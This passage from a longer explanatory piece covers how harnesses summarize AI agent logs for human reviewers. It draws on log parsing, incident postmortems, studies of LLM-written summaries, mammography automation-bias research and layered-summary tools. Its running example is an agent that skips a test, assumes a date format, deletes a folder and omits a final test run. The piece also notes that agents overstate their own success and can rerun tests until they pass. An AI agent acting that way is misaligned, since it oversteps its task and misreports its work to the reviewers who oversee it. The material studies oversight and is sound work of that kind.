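3. If the best match reaches a threshold, say 0.5, the line joins that template and Drain puts a wildcard wherever the words differ. The first two lines become `Imported row <*> dated <*>`. A line without a good match starts a new template.

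*System Log Parsing* (2022) explains that the log parser Drain uses a tree to limit how many templates it compares with each line, so it can parse a log while the system is still writing it.

Suppose the importer writes 10,000 lines in one night. Counting the templates reduces them to five entries:

| Template | Lines |
|---|---|
| `Imported row <*> dated <*>` | 9,941 |
| `Skipped row <*> without date` | 52 |
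| `Opened file <*>` | 3 |
| `Closed file <*>` | 3 |
| `Retried database connection after <*> seconds` | 1 |

An operator can now see the single retry, which would be hard to find in the full log. Monitoring tools also look for templates that have never occurred before and for sudden changes in counts. They group related events to show what else was going on. For example, the system in *Failure Identification from Unstable Log Data using Deep Learning* groups events by time window and task ID.

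The table doesn't show that one of the 9,941 imported rows has the date 2062-04-03, because a wildcard replaces the date. It also doesn't show that the importer swapped the day and the month. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025), which uses a language model to diagnose failures, can lose odd values in the same way, because it uses Drain to merge matching log lines and remove their values. Printing the earliest and latest date for each template would reveal the year 2062 but not the swap, because 3 April and 4 March are both ordinary dates.

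The other problem is a missing line. The importer should finish by writing `Totals match`, but that night it did not. A program can notice this only if it compares the log with earlier nights or with a list of expected lines. *Assess and Summarize* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a Microsoft alert of this type, titled "No Success Signal in the last 60 minutes", which required someone to decide in advance that a success signal was due.

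Parsers also have to decide how much to merge. *KELP* discusses lines that differ only in whether a program connected to an "internal" or an "external" service. If the parser puts both under one template, the count doesn't distinguish an unexpected external connection from the internal ones.

### Templates in an agent's log

Counting similar lines works well on the machine output in an agent's log. For example, a parser can reduce 212 lines about passing tests to one entry and leave three failures visible.

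Counting an agent's steps has the same weaknesses as counting entries in the importer's log. In the date-bug run, a count by tool hides the deletion of the cache folder among the 15 commands and doesn't show that the final test run is missing. Counting commands by program name would put the deletion in its own row, but the edit that assumes the day comes first would still be one of nine edits.

Rarity is also a worse guide to what matters in an agent's log than in a server log. A line that occurs once in a server log often deserves attention, but in an agent's log such lines include nearly all of the agent's commentary, because the agent words each remark differently. A tool that ranked entries by rarity would put this commentary above the commands the agent ran. The harness records which text is commentary, so a program can set it aside before counting.

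### Incident reports

When a service fails, the team writes an incident report, or postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines it as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took to resolve it, its causes and the follow-up work. Google's *Example Postmortem*, about an invented search engine for Shakespeare's works, opens with the length of the outage (66 minutes), the estimated number of lost queries (1.21 billion) and the cause (heavy load combined with a resource leak).

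Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* has fields for how the team detected the problem, who responded and how they restored service. Medrano Llama (2022) says a timeline should show when the cause was introduced, when the impact began, and when the problem was detected, mitigated and resolved. From these times, a team can calculate how long the problem went unnoticed.

*Step by Step*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, requires a source for each timeline entry, such as a monitoring graph or a log search. The writer records facts first and leaves causes for a later section. The timeline starts before the incident and moves forward to avoid hindsight bias. The guide also advises against looking for a single root cause, since large failures usually require several faults at once.

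Suppose the reviewer accepts the date-bug run and the company later imports files from an American office. An incident report might contain this timeline:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 10:12 | The agent assumes that the day comes first | Step 38 of the run |
| 1 June, 11:05 | The reviewer accepts the change | Approval record |
| 8 June, 02:00 | The importer reads the first American file | Importer's log |
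| 29 June, 09:15 | An accountant reports invoices with wrong dates | Support ticket |
| 29 June, 11:30 | The team restores the old parser | Version history |

The impact section would give the number of incorrect invoices. The follow-up section would include a task such as "reject any file whose sender has not stated a date format", which follows the guide's advice to make tasks actionable, specific and bounded.

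The evidence rule suits agent runs, and the combined report follows it by citing step numbers. But entries about events should link to tool calls and results, because a link to the agent's final message would prove only that the agent made the claim.

The way the team chooses entries is harder to copy. The team can put step 38 at the top because an accountant has since found the wrong dates. On 1 June, step 38 was one of nine edits, and the reviewer did not know that anything had failed.

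### Incident summaries written by language models

Microsoft built an early system of this type, called Oasis. Jin and colleagues, who developed it, studied more than 6,000 outages in 18 of the company's cloud systems between 2020 and 2022. The average outage set off about nine incident records, and the median time from the start of the impact to a finished summary was about an hour. Oasis collected the related records and had a fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 model summarize them. In a preliminary evaluation with 54 outage owners, its summaries ranked about as high as the engineers' summaries.

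Jin and colleagues calculated that Oasis was about 250 times faster than the median manual summary. This overstates the tool's speed advantage, because the hour counted for the manual summary starts when customers are first affected and so includes the time it took to notice the outage.

Google (2024) reported that a language model cut the time to draft a security incident summary by 51%. In a blind comparison, Google's security staff rated 50 model-written summaries 10% higher than 50 human-written ones. Google's program replaced long stretches of log and code with a short tag, so the model never received the raw logs. An earlier prompt had led the model to present investigators' hypotheses as conclusions. On very short inputs, the model invented most of the summary, so Google stopped using it for those.

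A later, more careful Google study was less favorable to LLM summaries. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) used 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. Security analysts read each incident's records and chose between the original human summary and one by Gemini 1.5 Flash. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%).

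| Reason the analysts gave | Against the model's summary | In favor of the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |

The two were about equally complete but differed in accuracy. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, but its first stage had run. Another claimed that a project's owner was improving security, which the records didn't mention. Other errors made incidents sound worse than they were, whereas agents' mistakes about their own work mostly make it sound more successful than it was.

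The prompt may explain some of the omissions the analysts complained about, because it specified two or three sentences for a junior colleague, without technical words. The summaries also came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that is now two years old.

In another part of the study, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts and wrote other summaries from scratch. They corrected factual errors in 59% of the drafts. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysts first had to learn about each incident, which may have hidden some of the time saved by editing, but the result gives little support to the earlier 51% figure.

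Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original summaries and preferred the drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). Kramer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's help may improve quality. But analysts had written the originals during their daily work and the edited versions in an experiment, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model's help from that of a second look. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment. Google staff used Google's model throughout.

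One analyst valued writing summaries because it made them check that every question from the start of the case had an answer. Someone who edits or reads a finished draft can skip that check.

InfoQ's *From Paging to Postmortem* (2026) reports Google engineers' account of using Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, at every stage of an outage.

The models in the Google studies worked from notes that people had already written. In *SLS-Bench*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) tested summaries written directly from logs. All three work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. They turned 90 public incident reports into synthetic logs averaging 56,000 lines and gave each model a tool for running Python code on the log. The model had to describe the system, recount the incident phase by phase, and state the cause with evidence.

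Two language models scored each summary against a reference summary, with 0.75 meaning a good match. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.73, and took at least $1.56 and seven minutes per log. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.49. The top models identified the chain of causes almost perfectly, but their scores for the timeline and supporting evidence were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. In the summaries with the weakest support, the model had usually left out or misread the critical evidence.

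These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real logs. A language model generated the logs and the references from the same description of each incident, and the judges never saw the logs. GPT-5.2 wrote the references and was one of the two judges, which might favor a model from the same company. However, the second judge, from Anthropic, ranked the models almost identically.

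Iakovlev and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 began by listing the log's size, time span, errors and templates, and that 21% of its tool outputs were of a type that a fixed program could have prepared in advance. A harness could likewise give a summarizing model the counts for an agent's run before the model starts reading.

### Evidence and causes

A correct diagnosis can rest on poor evidence. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that in work on the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, many correct diagnoses were not properly grounded in the data. The paper also cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, had reached the fix by a chaotic or unverified route.

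*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) found that models were much more likely to name the wrong cause when they fixed on an early idea, chose evidence arbitrarily or stopped making progress. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) also attributes the weakness of existing systems to how they extract evidence. *EviRCA* (2026) addresses this by having a fixed program extract the evidence and using a language model only for the final reasoning. The combined report for the date-bug run divides the work in a similar way.

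People who read LLM-written failure diagnoses also seem to want the evidence most. For *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write reports on failed overnight tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Six Westermo practitioners rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them. They found the log excerpts useful even when they rejected the proposed cause, because the excerpts showed them where to look.

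The raters disliked the sections on the model's reasoning and could not interpret its stated confidence. Wrong timestamps made some cited log entries hard to find. One participant worried that if a report calls something normal, "you might not even think about looking there". With six raters, two failures and no confirmed causes to compare against, the study cannot show how often the reports were right. Two authors work at Westermo.

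### Reviewing a run without a known failure

All of these evaluations start from a failure. Every log in *SLS-Bench* contains an incident and the model is prompted to find its root cause, so the scores do not measure what it would write about a log in which nothing failed. It might invent a problem or mistake a routine retry for the cause of one. A reviewer needs a report that can also conclude that the run was fine, but only on good evidence.

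*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects 22 incidents from one agent system, between April and June 2026, in which no automated indicator showed a problem. The team's postmortems had to name three causes for each incident: the event that triggered it, the flaw that spread it, and whatever had hidden it until a person noticed.

Before anything has failed, reviewers can ask which of the reported checks would still pass if the result were wrong. In the date-bug run, the 18 importer tests would still pass if none of them covered an ambiguous date.

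When no failure is known, the reviewer can still compare the run with what should have happened, just as the alert for a missing success signal fires when an expected event doesn't occur. An operations team bases its expectations on earlier nights. An agent's run is often the first of its type, so the expectations have to come from the request, the plan and the project's rules. For the date-bug run, they would include a full test run after the last edit, no newly skipped tests and no deletions outside the task. A program could check all three, but nobody had written down an expectation about the date format.

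## How the choice of steps in a summary steers the reviewer

The combined report on the date-bug run refers to 14 of the 60 steps. A reviewer with ten minutes will spend them on those 14 and will probably treat the other 46 as routine. If the report omits step 38, the reviewer may be worse off than with no report, because without one they would at least know that nobody had checked the steps.

A gap is harder to notice in a summary that reads smoothly. The agent's four claims cover the cause, the repair, the new tests and a passing result, in that order. A reader who knows how bug fixes usually go will assume the ordinary steps happened in between, and nothing in the text shows where the skipped test belongs.

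Radiologists and psychologists have studied this effect for over twenty years. The people they studied were reading X-rays, shopping or searching the web, so the numbers below do not apply to people reviewing agent runs.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection software marks possible cancers on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The human reader still has to examine the whole image and decide whether to recall the patient for more tests.

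Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, along with marks made by cancer-detection software. They chose the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9. Later, 19 other readers judged the same mammograms without the software.

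| Type of case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

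The last row shows why readers trust an unmarked image. The software put about two marks on the average case, so an image without any was evidence that the patient was healthy. Relying on that evidence helped readers judge healthy patients correctly but made them worse at detecting cancers the software had missed.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two conditions at random, which weakens the comparison. They added the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly. The readers with the software also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, which could be chance but may mean that they were less skilled. They did 25 points worse on unmarked cancers, though, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

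The readers with the software had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers. This time it missed two thirds, but four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the proportion had stayed the same. A reviewer who has seen twenty good reports from a harness could be just as slow to notice that the twenty-first is worse.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may stop searching early when they see no marks, or they may notice a suspicious spot and decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. In the second case, a reviewer who opens the log and finds the deleted cache folder might still dismiss it because it is not among the problems the report lists.

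The earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks, had found no average effect. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed the data by the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the cancer. With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most skilled recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hard ones (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). Six readers are very few, and the researchers drew the group boundaries after seeing the data. But a test of agent reports that measures only the average effect on reviewers could miss a similar loss among experts on the hardest runs.

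Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms also helps radiologists. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, describes a study in which radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after they began using the software, even though they rejected 97.4% of its marks. A selection of steps can therefore be useful even if most of them are false alarms, provided that the reviewer can dismiss each one quickly.

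### Looking before seeing the marks

In the United States, radiologists must read the image before they see the computer's marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order on students without medical training. One in ten of the mammograms they searched contained a cancer. Of every 100 cancers, 60 had a correct mark, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had none.

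Students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 21% when they judged the image before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came from the cancers with a mark in the wrong place. Judging the image first made no clear difference for cancers with no mark, and students who did so missed slightly more of the correctly marked ones (11% instead of 6%).

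In another experiment, Kunar let students choose, after their first judgment, whether to see the marks. They chose to see them for only 34% of the images and missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically.

Trade publications describe related experiments. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* covers a study in which people explored images less completely when detection software was present. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a design in which the software showed its result only for a region the participant had already selected. With this design, the software's misses no longer affected performance, and there was a small benefit when targets were rare.

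A harness could copy this by showing the reviewer the changed files before the report. The evidence for doing so is weakest for unmarked targets, which matter most, because Kunar's students showed no clear improvement on them. A first look at a long run can also take an hour, compared with about a second for an image.

### Wording and order

A summary also steers reviewers by how it describes the steps it includes. For example, it could describe step 44 as clearing a stale cache or as deleting a folder that version control does not track. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reviewer is more likely to ask about the step after reading the second.

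Models fairly often change the tone of what they summarize. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize product reviews and news interviews, and another model classified each text as positive, negative or neutral. The summary and the original were classified differently in 21.86% of cases. Few negative texts got positive summaries. In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of summaries depending on the model. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers did not test the summaries on people.

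Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health issues. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with no summary. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

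Reading order also affected how online shoppers rated products. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, first from the description and then after seeing an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. Whichever source came first anchored the rating. Reviews could still change an impression left by the summary, but the summary could not displace one left by the reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

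If reviewers of agent runs behave similarly, the sections of the combined report are in the wrong order. The report opens with a model-written sentence about the purpose of the run and ends with the open questions. If the questions came first, the reviewer would see the date assumption before reading that the agent had fixed the dates.

Reading more may weaken the effect of wording, but the evidence is limited. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, described either as lives saved or as lives lost. When students opened at most one information card before deciding, the two wordings produced a 19-point difference. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have been harder to sway to begin with.

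### When a model proposes and a person verifies

Steering also affects the people who label agent runs for research. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang and colleagues needed the exact step at which each failed web-research run went wrong. The logs were too long to read without guidance, so they had a model suggest where to look:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 received the question, the agent's wrong answer, the correct answer and the complete log. It proposed a few regions that might contain the error, with a reason and a type of error for each.
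2. One of four annotators, all from the research team, checked the proposals against the log. The annotator could move the error to an earlier step, change its type or reject the proposal.
3. The annotator recorded one critical step, defined as the earliest decision that set the run on its wrong path, and a short span of steps that would also count as correct.

The annotators' guide told them to trace the wrong answer back through the log, then read forward to the first harmful decision, and never to use the correct answer to justify a label. These precautions are sensible, but an annotator who finds a plausible error in a proposed region has little reason to read the rest of the log. Errors in the unmarked steps may then be missed, as a cancer can be on an unmarked mammogram.

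The proposals may also lean toward late steps. Liang and colleagues argue that a single pass over a log tends to pick out a later symptom instead of the original mistake, which is less visible. In their labels, 45.9% of the critical errors fall in the last third of the run. Search agents may really fail late, or the annotators may have accepted some late proposals too readily. Each run had only one annotator, so there is no second label that could show which explanation is right.

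The procedure also excludes some kinds of failure. The annotators discarded 431 of the 1,674 runs with wrong answers, and they were allowed to discard a run if it contained several independent errors of similar weight. It would be hard to choose one critical step to report for the date-bug run, because steps 31, 38 and 44 are separate problems.

A blind sample would show how much the proposals steered the annotators. The researchers could draw 30 runs at random and have two new people find the critical step in each without seeing any proposals. The two will sometimes disagree, and their rate of disagreement is the baseline. If the original labels differ from the blind ones much more often than that, the proposals probably influenced the original labels. If the blind labels also fall earlier in the run, the original lean toward late steps came from the procedure.

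At three hours a run, this would take each reader about 90 hours. Liang and colleagues did run a blind check on a question that takes less time to answer, whether a model had correctly graded suggested repairs. A person who could not see the model's verdicts agreed with 91.6% of them.

A team that runs agents can test its own reports in the same way. Occasionally, someone reads a whole log without seeing the report and lists the steps that matter, and the team compares that list with the steps flagged in the report.

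### Six rules for choosing steps

A harness can follow fixed rules about what a report must mention instead of asking a model what is important. The table applies six such rules to the date-bug run, with some invented details: both network calls were downloads, a model lists four assumptions, and six of the agent's searches found nothing, including one for the date format.

| The report names every | Lines | What it catches | False alarms |
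|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | 3 | Step 44 | The two downloads |
| Disabled or skipped check | 1 | Step 31 | None |
| Departure from the request or plan | 4 | Steps 31 and 44; no full test run at the end | The two added tests, on one line |
| Assumption | 4 | Step 38 | Three harmless assumptions |
| Piece of information sought and not found | 6 | The search for the date format, which points to step 38 | Five other searches |
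| Part of the agreed scope not examined | 1 | No full test run after the last edit | None |

The six rules produce 15 items once duplicates are merged. Four of these items matter: the three steps and the missing test run. Leaving out the rules on departures and unsuccessful searches would cut the list to nine items and keep all four.

Using the shorter list for other runs would be a mistake, because it suits only this one. In the simulated company, the agent gave its own account a colleague's name, a change that was reversible and disabled no check. The summary would still include the renaming under the rule on departures, and the fact that the agent never learned where the repository was under the rule on information not found.

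Some false alarms take longer to dismiss than others. A reviewer can dismiss a download at a glance if the summary line includes the address. Dismissing a flagged assumption takes longer, because the reviewer has to think about whether it is true. Departures from the plan are often harmless, so a rule that flags them will flag many that need no action.

The assumption rule is the hardest to apply, and it is the only one certain to point to step 38 if the agent never searched for the date format. A narrower version would list an assumption only when a different choice would change the output and neither the request nor the log settles which choice is right. This would leave out the assumption that commas separate the columns, which the files confirm. But a model has to apply this filter, and if it also assumes that dates are day-first, it will leave out step 38.

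The rule on unexamined material needs a limit, or the summary will list every file in the project that the agent did not open. In the date-bug run, the limit is the full test suite, because the agent was asked to break nothing else. The rule may matter more than the others for web research, because Liang and colleagues attribute 22.8% of their failed runs to a source or line of search that the agent never tried, and that mistake does not appear in any step of the log.

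The rules still miss some failures. In a quarter of the same runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in pages the agent had retrieved. A rule requiring the summary to name evidence that conflicts with the result could catch some of these failures, but a model would have to find the conflict, and long research runs contain many conflicting pages.

Readers tend to assume unmarked items are safe, so the report should also include the results of rules that found nothing. A line such as "No messages sent; 2 network calls checked" shows the reviewer what the harness looked for. If the harness has no rule for assumptions, the report should include "assumptions not checked" instead of leaving the space blank.

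## Layered summaries that open onto the full log

The six rules for choosing steps reduce the date-bug run from 60 steps to 15 items. A run of 600 steps might produce 150 items, too many to read as a list. In a layered summary, the reviewer starts with a short overview, can open any part of it for a more detailed summary, and can continue down to the steps in the log.

### How a harness builds the layers

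The harness works from the bottom up:

1. It numbers the steps and divides them into phases, so that every step belongs to exactly one phase.
2. A language model summarizes each phase and gives the step numbers behind every sentence.
3. The model summarizes the phase summaries. For a very long run, it first combines neighboring phases into chapters, which adds a level.
4. A program links each sentence to the sentences that the model condensed into it and passes their step numbers upward.

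This is split-and-merge summarization, except that the harness keeps the intermediate summaries. *ReTrace* (2025) uses the same arrangement for a model's written reasoning, with overviews of phases, summaries of the parts of each phase, and the original text.

If the model wrote sentence *u* from sentences *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and *S*(*v*) is the set of steps behind *v*, then

*S*(*u*) = *S*(*v*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*v*ₘ)

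Sentences in higher layers link to more steps in the log. A sentence such as "the agent fixed the parser" could link to 30 of the 60 steps, so the reviewer also needs a link to the three or four sentences in the layer just below it.

### Ways to group the steps

A harness can group steps in several ways, and each makes different things hard to see.

| Steps grouped by | Groups in the date-bug run | What the reviewer may miss |
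|---|---|---|
| Plan item | Find the cause; fix the parser; run the full test suite | The deleted folder (44), which fits no item; the partial test run (52), if the harness files it under the full suite |
| Time | Four blocks of 15 steps | The connection between the skipped test (31) and the last test run (52), which fall in different blocks |
| File | Parser; export tests; importer tests; everything else | The order of events, including the lack of a full test run after the last edit (49) |
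| Change of activity | Reading; editing; testing | The content of the edits, since skipping a test (31) looks like any other edit |

Plan items are a natural way to organize a summary because reviewers often already know the plan, but they draw attention to whether the agent followed it. A researcher interviewed for *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked that an agent had kept to the plan and only later found a coding error that had changed the result.

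Fixed rules can detect a change of activity. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) sorts the steps of different coding agents into nine types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, and derives phases of work from the sequence. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses text-matching rules to sort steps into 13 types, with separate labels for a check that passed, a failed test and a repeated edit to the same file. Separate labels for passes and failures help in a layered summary because a phase labeled only "testing" could have ended either way. But both sets of rules were made to compare agents. They would mark step 23 of the date-bug run as a failure and step 52 as a pass without showing that step 52 ran far fewer tests.

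A language model can group steps by meaning, but it may get the groups wrong. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), agents arranged scattered information about meetings, project issues and design proposals into hierarchies. For all three, they made more errors in the relations between the upper groups than between the items below. Half of the outputs on project issues had no layer of parent issues, and whether the layer appeared varied between runs. Agent logs should be easier to group because they have a fixed order, but a model that chooses the phases may still produce different overviews of the same log.

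Since the step numbers never change, the harness can also group the same log in several ways. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing multi-agent systems, lets users filter the steps by agent or status. Five of the 12 developers who tested it used the filters to look at successes and failures separately.

### Layered summaries in use

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses layered summaries to look for abuse of the feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A model first condenses each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges.

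The second level can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows. One request to click a button may be a software test, but many such requests may come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Rerunning a failing test once is routine, but a summary of a whole phase could show that an agent reran the test until it happened to pass.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original exchanges. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether the use was harmful, which is an easier standard than including every step that could change a reviewer's decision. The second level was harder to measure, so the staff checked it during their work. If a reviewer agreed that a report pointed to a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is a good safeguard because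 it doesn't depend on which exchanges the model cited. But reviewers read the exchanges only when a report already looks suspicious. If the first-level summary omits the only sign of harm, they have no reason to read the exchanges, although Anthropic also uses separate classifiers on individual exchanges.

Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that uses the web, shows a single run in layers, with the agent's actions listed under each step of its plan. When the user collapses a step, a summary replaces its actions. Icons beside relevant actions open the matching screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), who tested the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, warn that a summary of the overall process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out.

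*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a system that relies less on prose. Developers interviewed during its design distrusted summaries written by agents and wanted to see actions. Each request to the coding agent has its own tab, with a card for every subtask or second agent. The card shows the actions as a diagram, marks failed ones in red, and gives the total time, tokens and cost. Clicking an action opens its record in the log.

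In Sheng and colleagues' tool, the top level is a table of the agents' plans that marks each planned action as completed, failed or not started. The second level lists the operations within an action, and the third is the log. Suh and colleagues' system, Atlas, shows a research run as a tree that starts from the research goal. Each node is one turn of the agent, and side branches show directions it postponed or ruled out.

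Three of these teams compared their systems with a plainer view of the same kind of run:

| System | Participants | Compared with | Result with layers, then without |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 20 people who had used coding agents | The coding agent's normal log | Correct answers about the run: 95%, 76%. Time per answer: 44.0 s, 99.7 s |
| DiLLS (Sheng and colleagues) | 12 developers | A log in time order | Failures reported in 20 minutes: 3.67, 2.25. Confidence out of 5: 4.50, 3.42 |
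| Atlas (Suh and colleagues) | 14 researchers | A chat window with the agent's documents | Median rating for understanding the agent's decisions: 6.0, 3.8 |

The results favor layered summaries, but none of the studies shows that they help reviewers decide better whether to accept a run. Only Yan and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, and their questions were about how the run went. The participants in Sheng and colleagues' study knew that all four runs had ended in a wrong answer. The researchers had no agreed list of failures, so the developers may have reported more failures without being more accurate, and their higher confidence could be unwarranted.

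Developers using DiLLS also agreed with each other more. Of the failures found with the tool, 58% were reported by all three people who examined the same run, compared with 20% for the plain log. Sheng and colleagues see this as closer agreement in judgment, but a table that marks the same entries as failed for everyone would also raise agreement, even if the marks were wrong. Some of the marks come from the agents, which the system prompts to assess their own progress. In one case, the agents reported progress after finding a web address they had already found under the previous plan. The participant saw that the new plan had achieved nothing more than the old one, then opened the details and found that the agents did not seem to have considered everything they had learned under earlier plans.

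The Atlas study relied on participants' own ratings, but its comparison was fair in one important way, since the chat window contained the same postponed and rejected directions as the tree. Participants often overlooked them in the chat, so the arrangement made a difference. Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

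### Losses from one level to the next

A model writes each phase summary from the log, but the model that writes the overview reads only those summaries. If a phase summary leaves out the deletion at step 44, the overview cannot include it, and no sentence links to that step. A reviewer could then follow every link without reaching the deletion.

Suppose a run has three levels of summary and each keeps a given decisive step with probability 0.9. The overview then includes that step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. If the run has three decisive steps, as the date-bug run does, all three reach the overview with probability 0.73³, or about 0.39. For the overview to include a given step with probability 0.9, each level would have to keep it with probability 0.965.

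If only the top-level summary drops a step, a reviewer who opens the summary below will still find it. But 10 of the 27 percentage points of loss occur in the lowest-level summaries, and those steps appear only in the log.

Readers recover from bad summaries when they can tell something is wrong. In *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (2021), people used layered summaries of recorded speech and rated 71.4% of the 556 shortest summaries as accurate. They found the meaning of 140 of them unclear and worked it out in 92.9% of those cases, either by going down level by level or by jumping straight to the source they preferred. They looked further because the wording was unclear, and a fluent phase summary that omits a deletion would not prompt a reviewer to do the same.

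The calculation assumes that each level drops steps independently, which is unlikely when the same model writes every level from similar instructions. Suppose every level keeps the nine in ten decisive steps that are easy to notice, but the lowest level always drops the rest because they look routine. The overview would then mention 90% of the decisive steps instead of 73%, but generating a second layered summary would not help. It would miss the same 10%, whereas with independent losses only 7% of the decisive steps would be missing from both overviews. The day-first assumption could easily be one of the steps that a model drops every time.

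The estimate of 73% also assumes that every level is equally likely to keep a step. Upper levels have less room for each step, so they probably drop more. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 from bottom to top, only 60% of decisive steps reach the overview. A step can also survive in a weaker form. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), which had people summarize each other's summaries, tracked whether each fact was still present, and also whether it had lost significant detail or been contradicted by a later summary. If a phase summary turns "marked the export test as skipped" into "adjusted the tests", the step no longer looks important, and the model writing the next level may drop it.

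A layered summary may have more levels than the reviewer can see. *TraceSIR* (2026), a system that writes reports on agent runs, first separately shortens each piece of reasoning, action or result that exceeds a set length. This makes long logs manageable, but a harness that did the same to the output of step 23 could lose the name of the failing export test before any model summarized the phase.

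### Keeping flagged steps visible

The most direct remedy is for a program to copy the line for each step flagged by the selection rules into every level above, without letting the model reword or remove it. If the rules catch a decisive step with probability 0.9, the overview shows it with probability 0.9, however many levels there are. But the overview of a long run fills up with flagged lines. A harness could copy deletions and skipped checks in full and give only a count of common, mostly harmless items such as downloads, although someone then has to decide which items are harmless.

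Each collapsed group can show how many steps it contains, how many failed, and how many have no sentence linking to them, since a program can easily compute these counts. Failure counts alone would not be enough, because in the date-bug run the agent skipped the test, assumed the date format and deleted the folder without causing an error. A display like VibeTrace's, which marks failed actions in red, would mark step 23 at most.

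A collapsed group should also show a warning if anything inside it has one. The warning then reaches the top level, but it is less informative at each level up. If 2% of steps have a flag, spread at random, a group of 20 steps has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 200 has a 98% chance. Almost every group near the top of a long run would have a warning, so the reviewer also needs to see the number and type of flags.

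Here is the date-bug run in three levels, with the phases divided roughly by activity and some invented details. The top level is the overview:

> The agent changed how the importer reads dates and added two tests. The run took 60 steps in 4 phases. The flagged items are 1 deleted folder, 1 newly skipped test, 1 unconfirmed assumption, and the lack of a full test run after the last edit.

The second level has one row for each phase:

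| Steps | Model's summary | Counts | Lines copied by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Looked for the cause of the wrong dates | 10 reads, 2 commands, 2 network calls | Two downloads (7, 12) |
| 15–30 | Changed the parser, ran the tests and fixed two failures | 7 reads, 4 edits, 5 commands | Full suite: 212 passed, 3 failed (23) |
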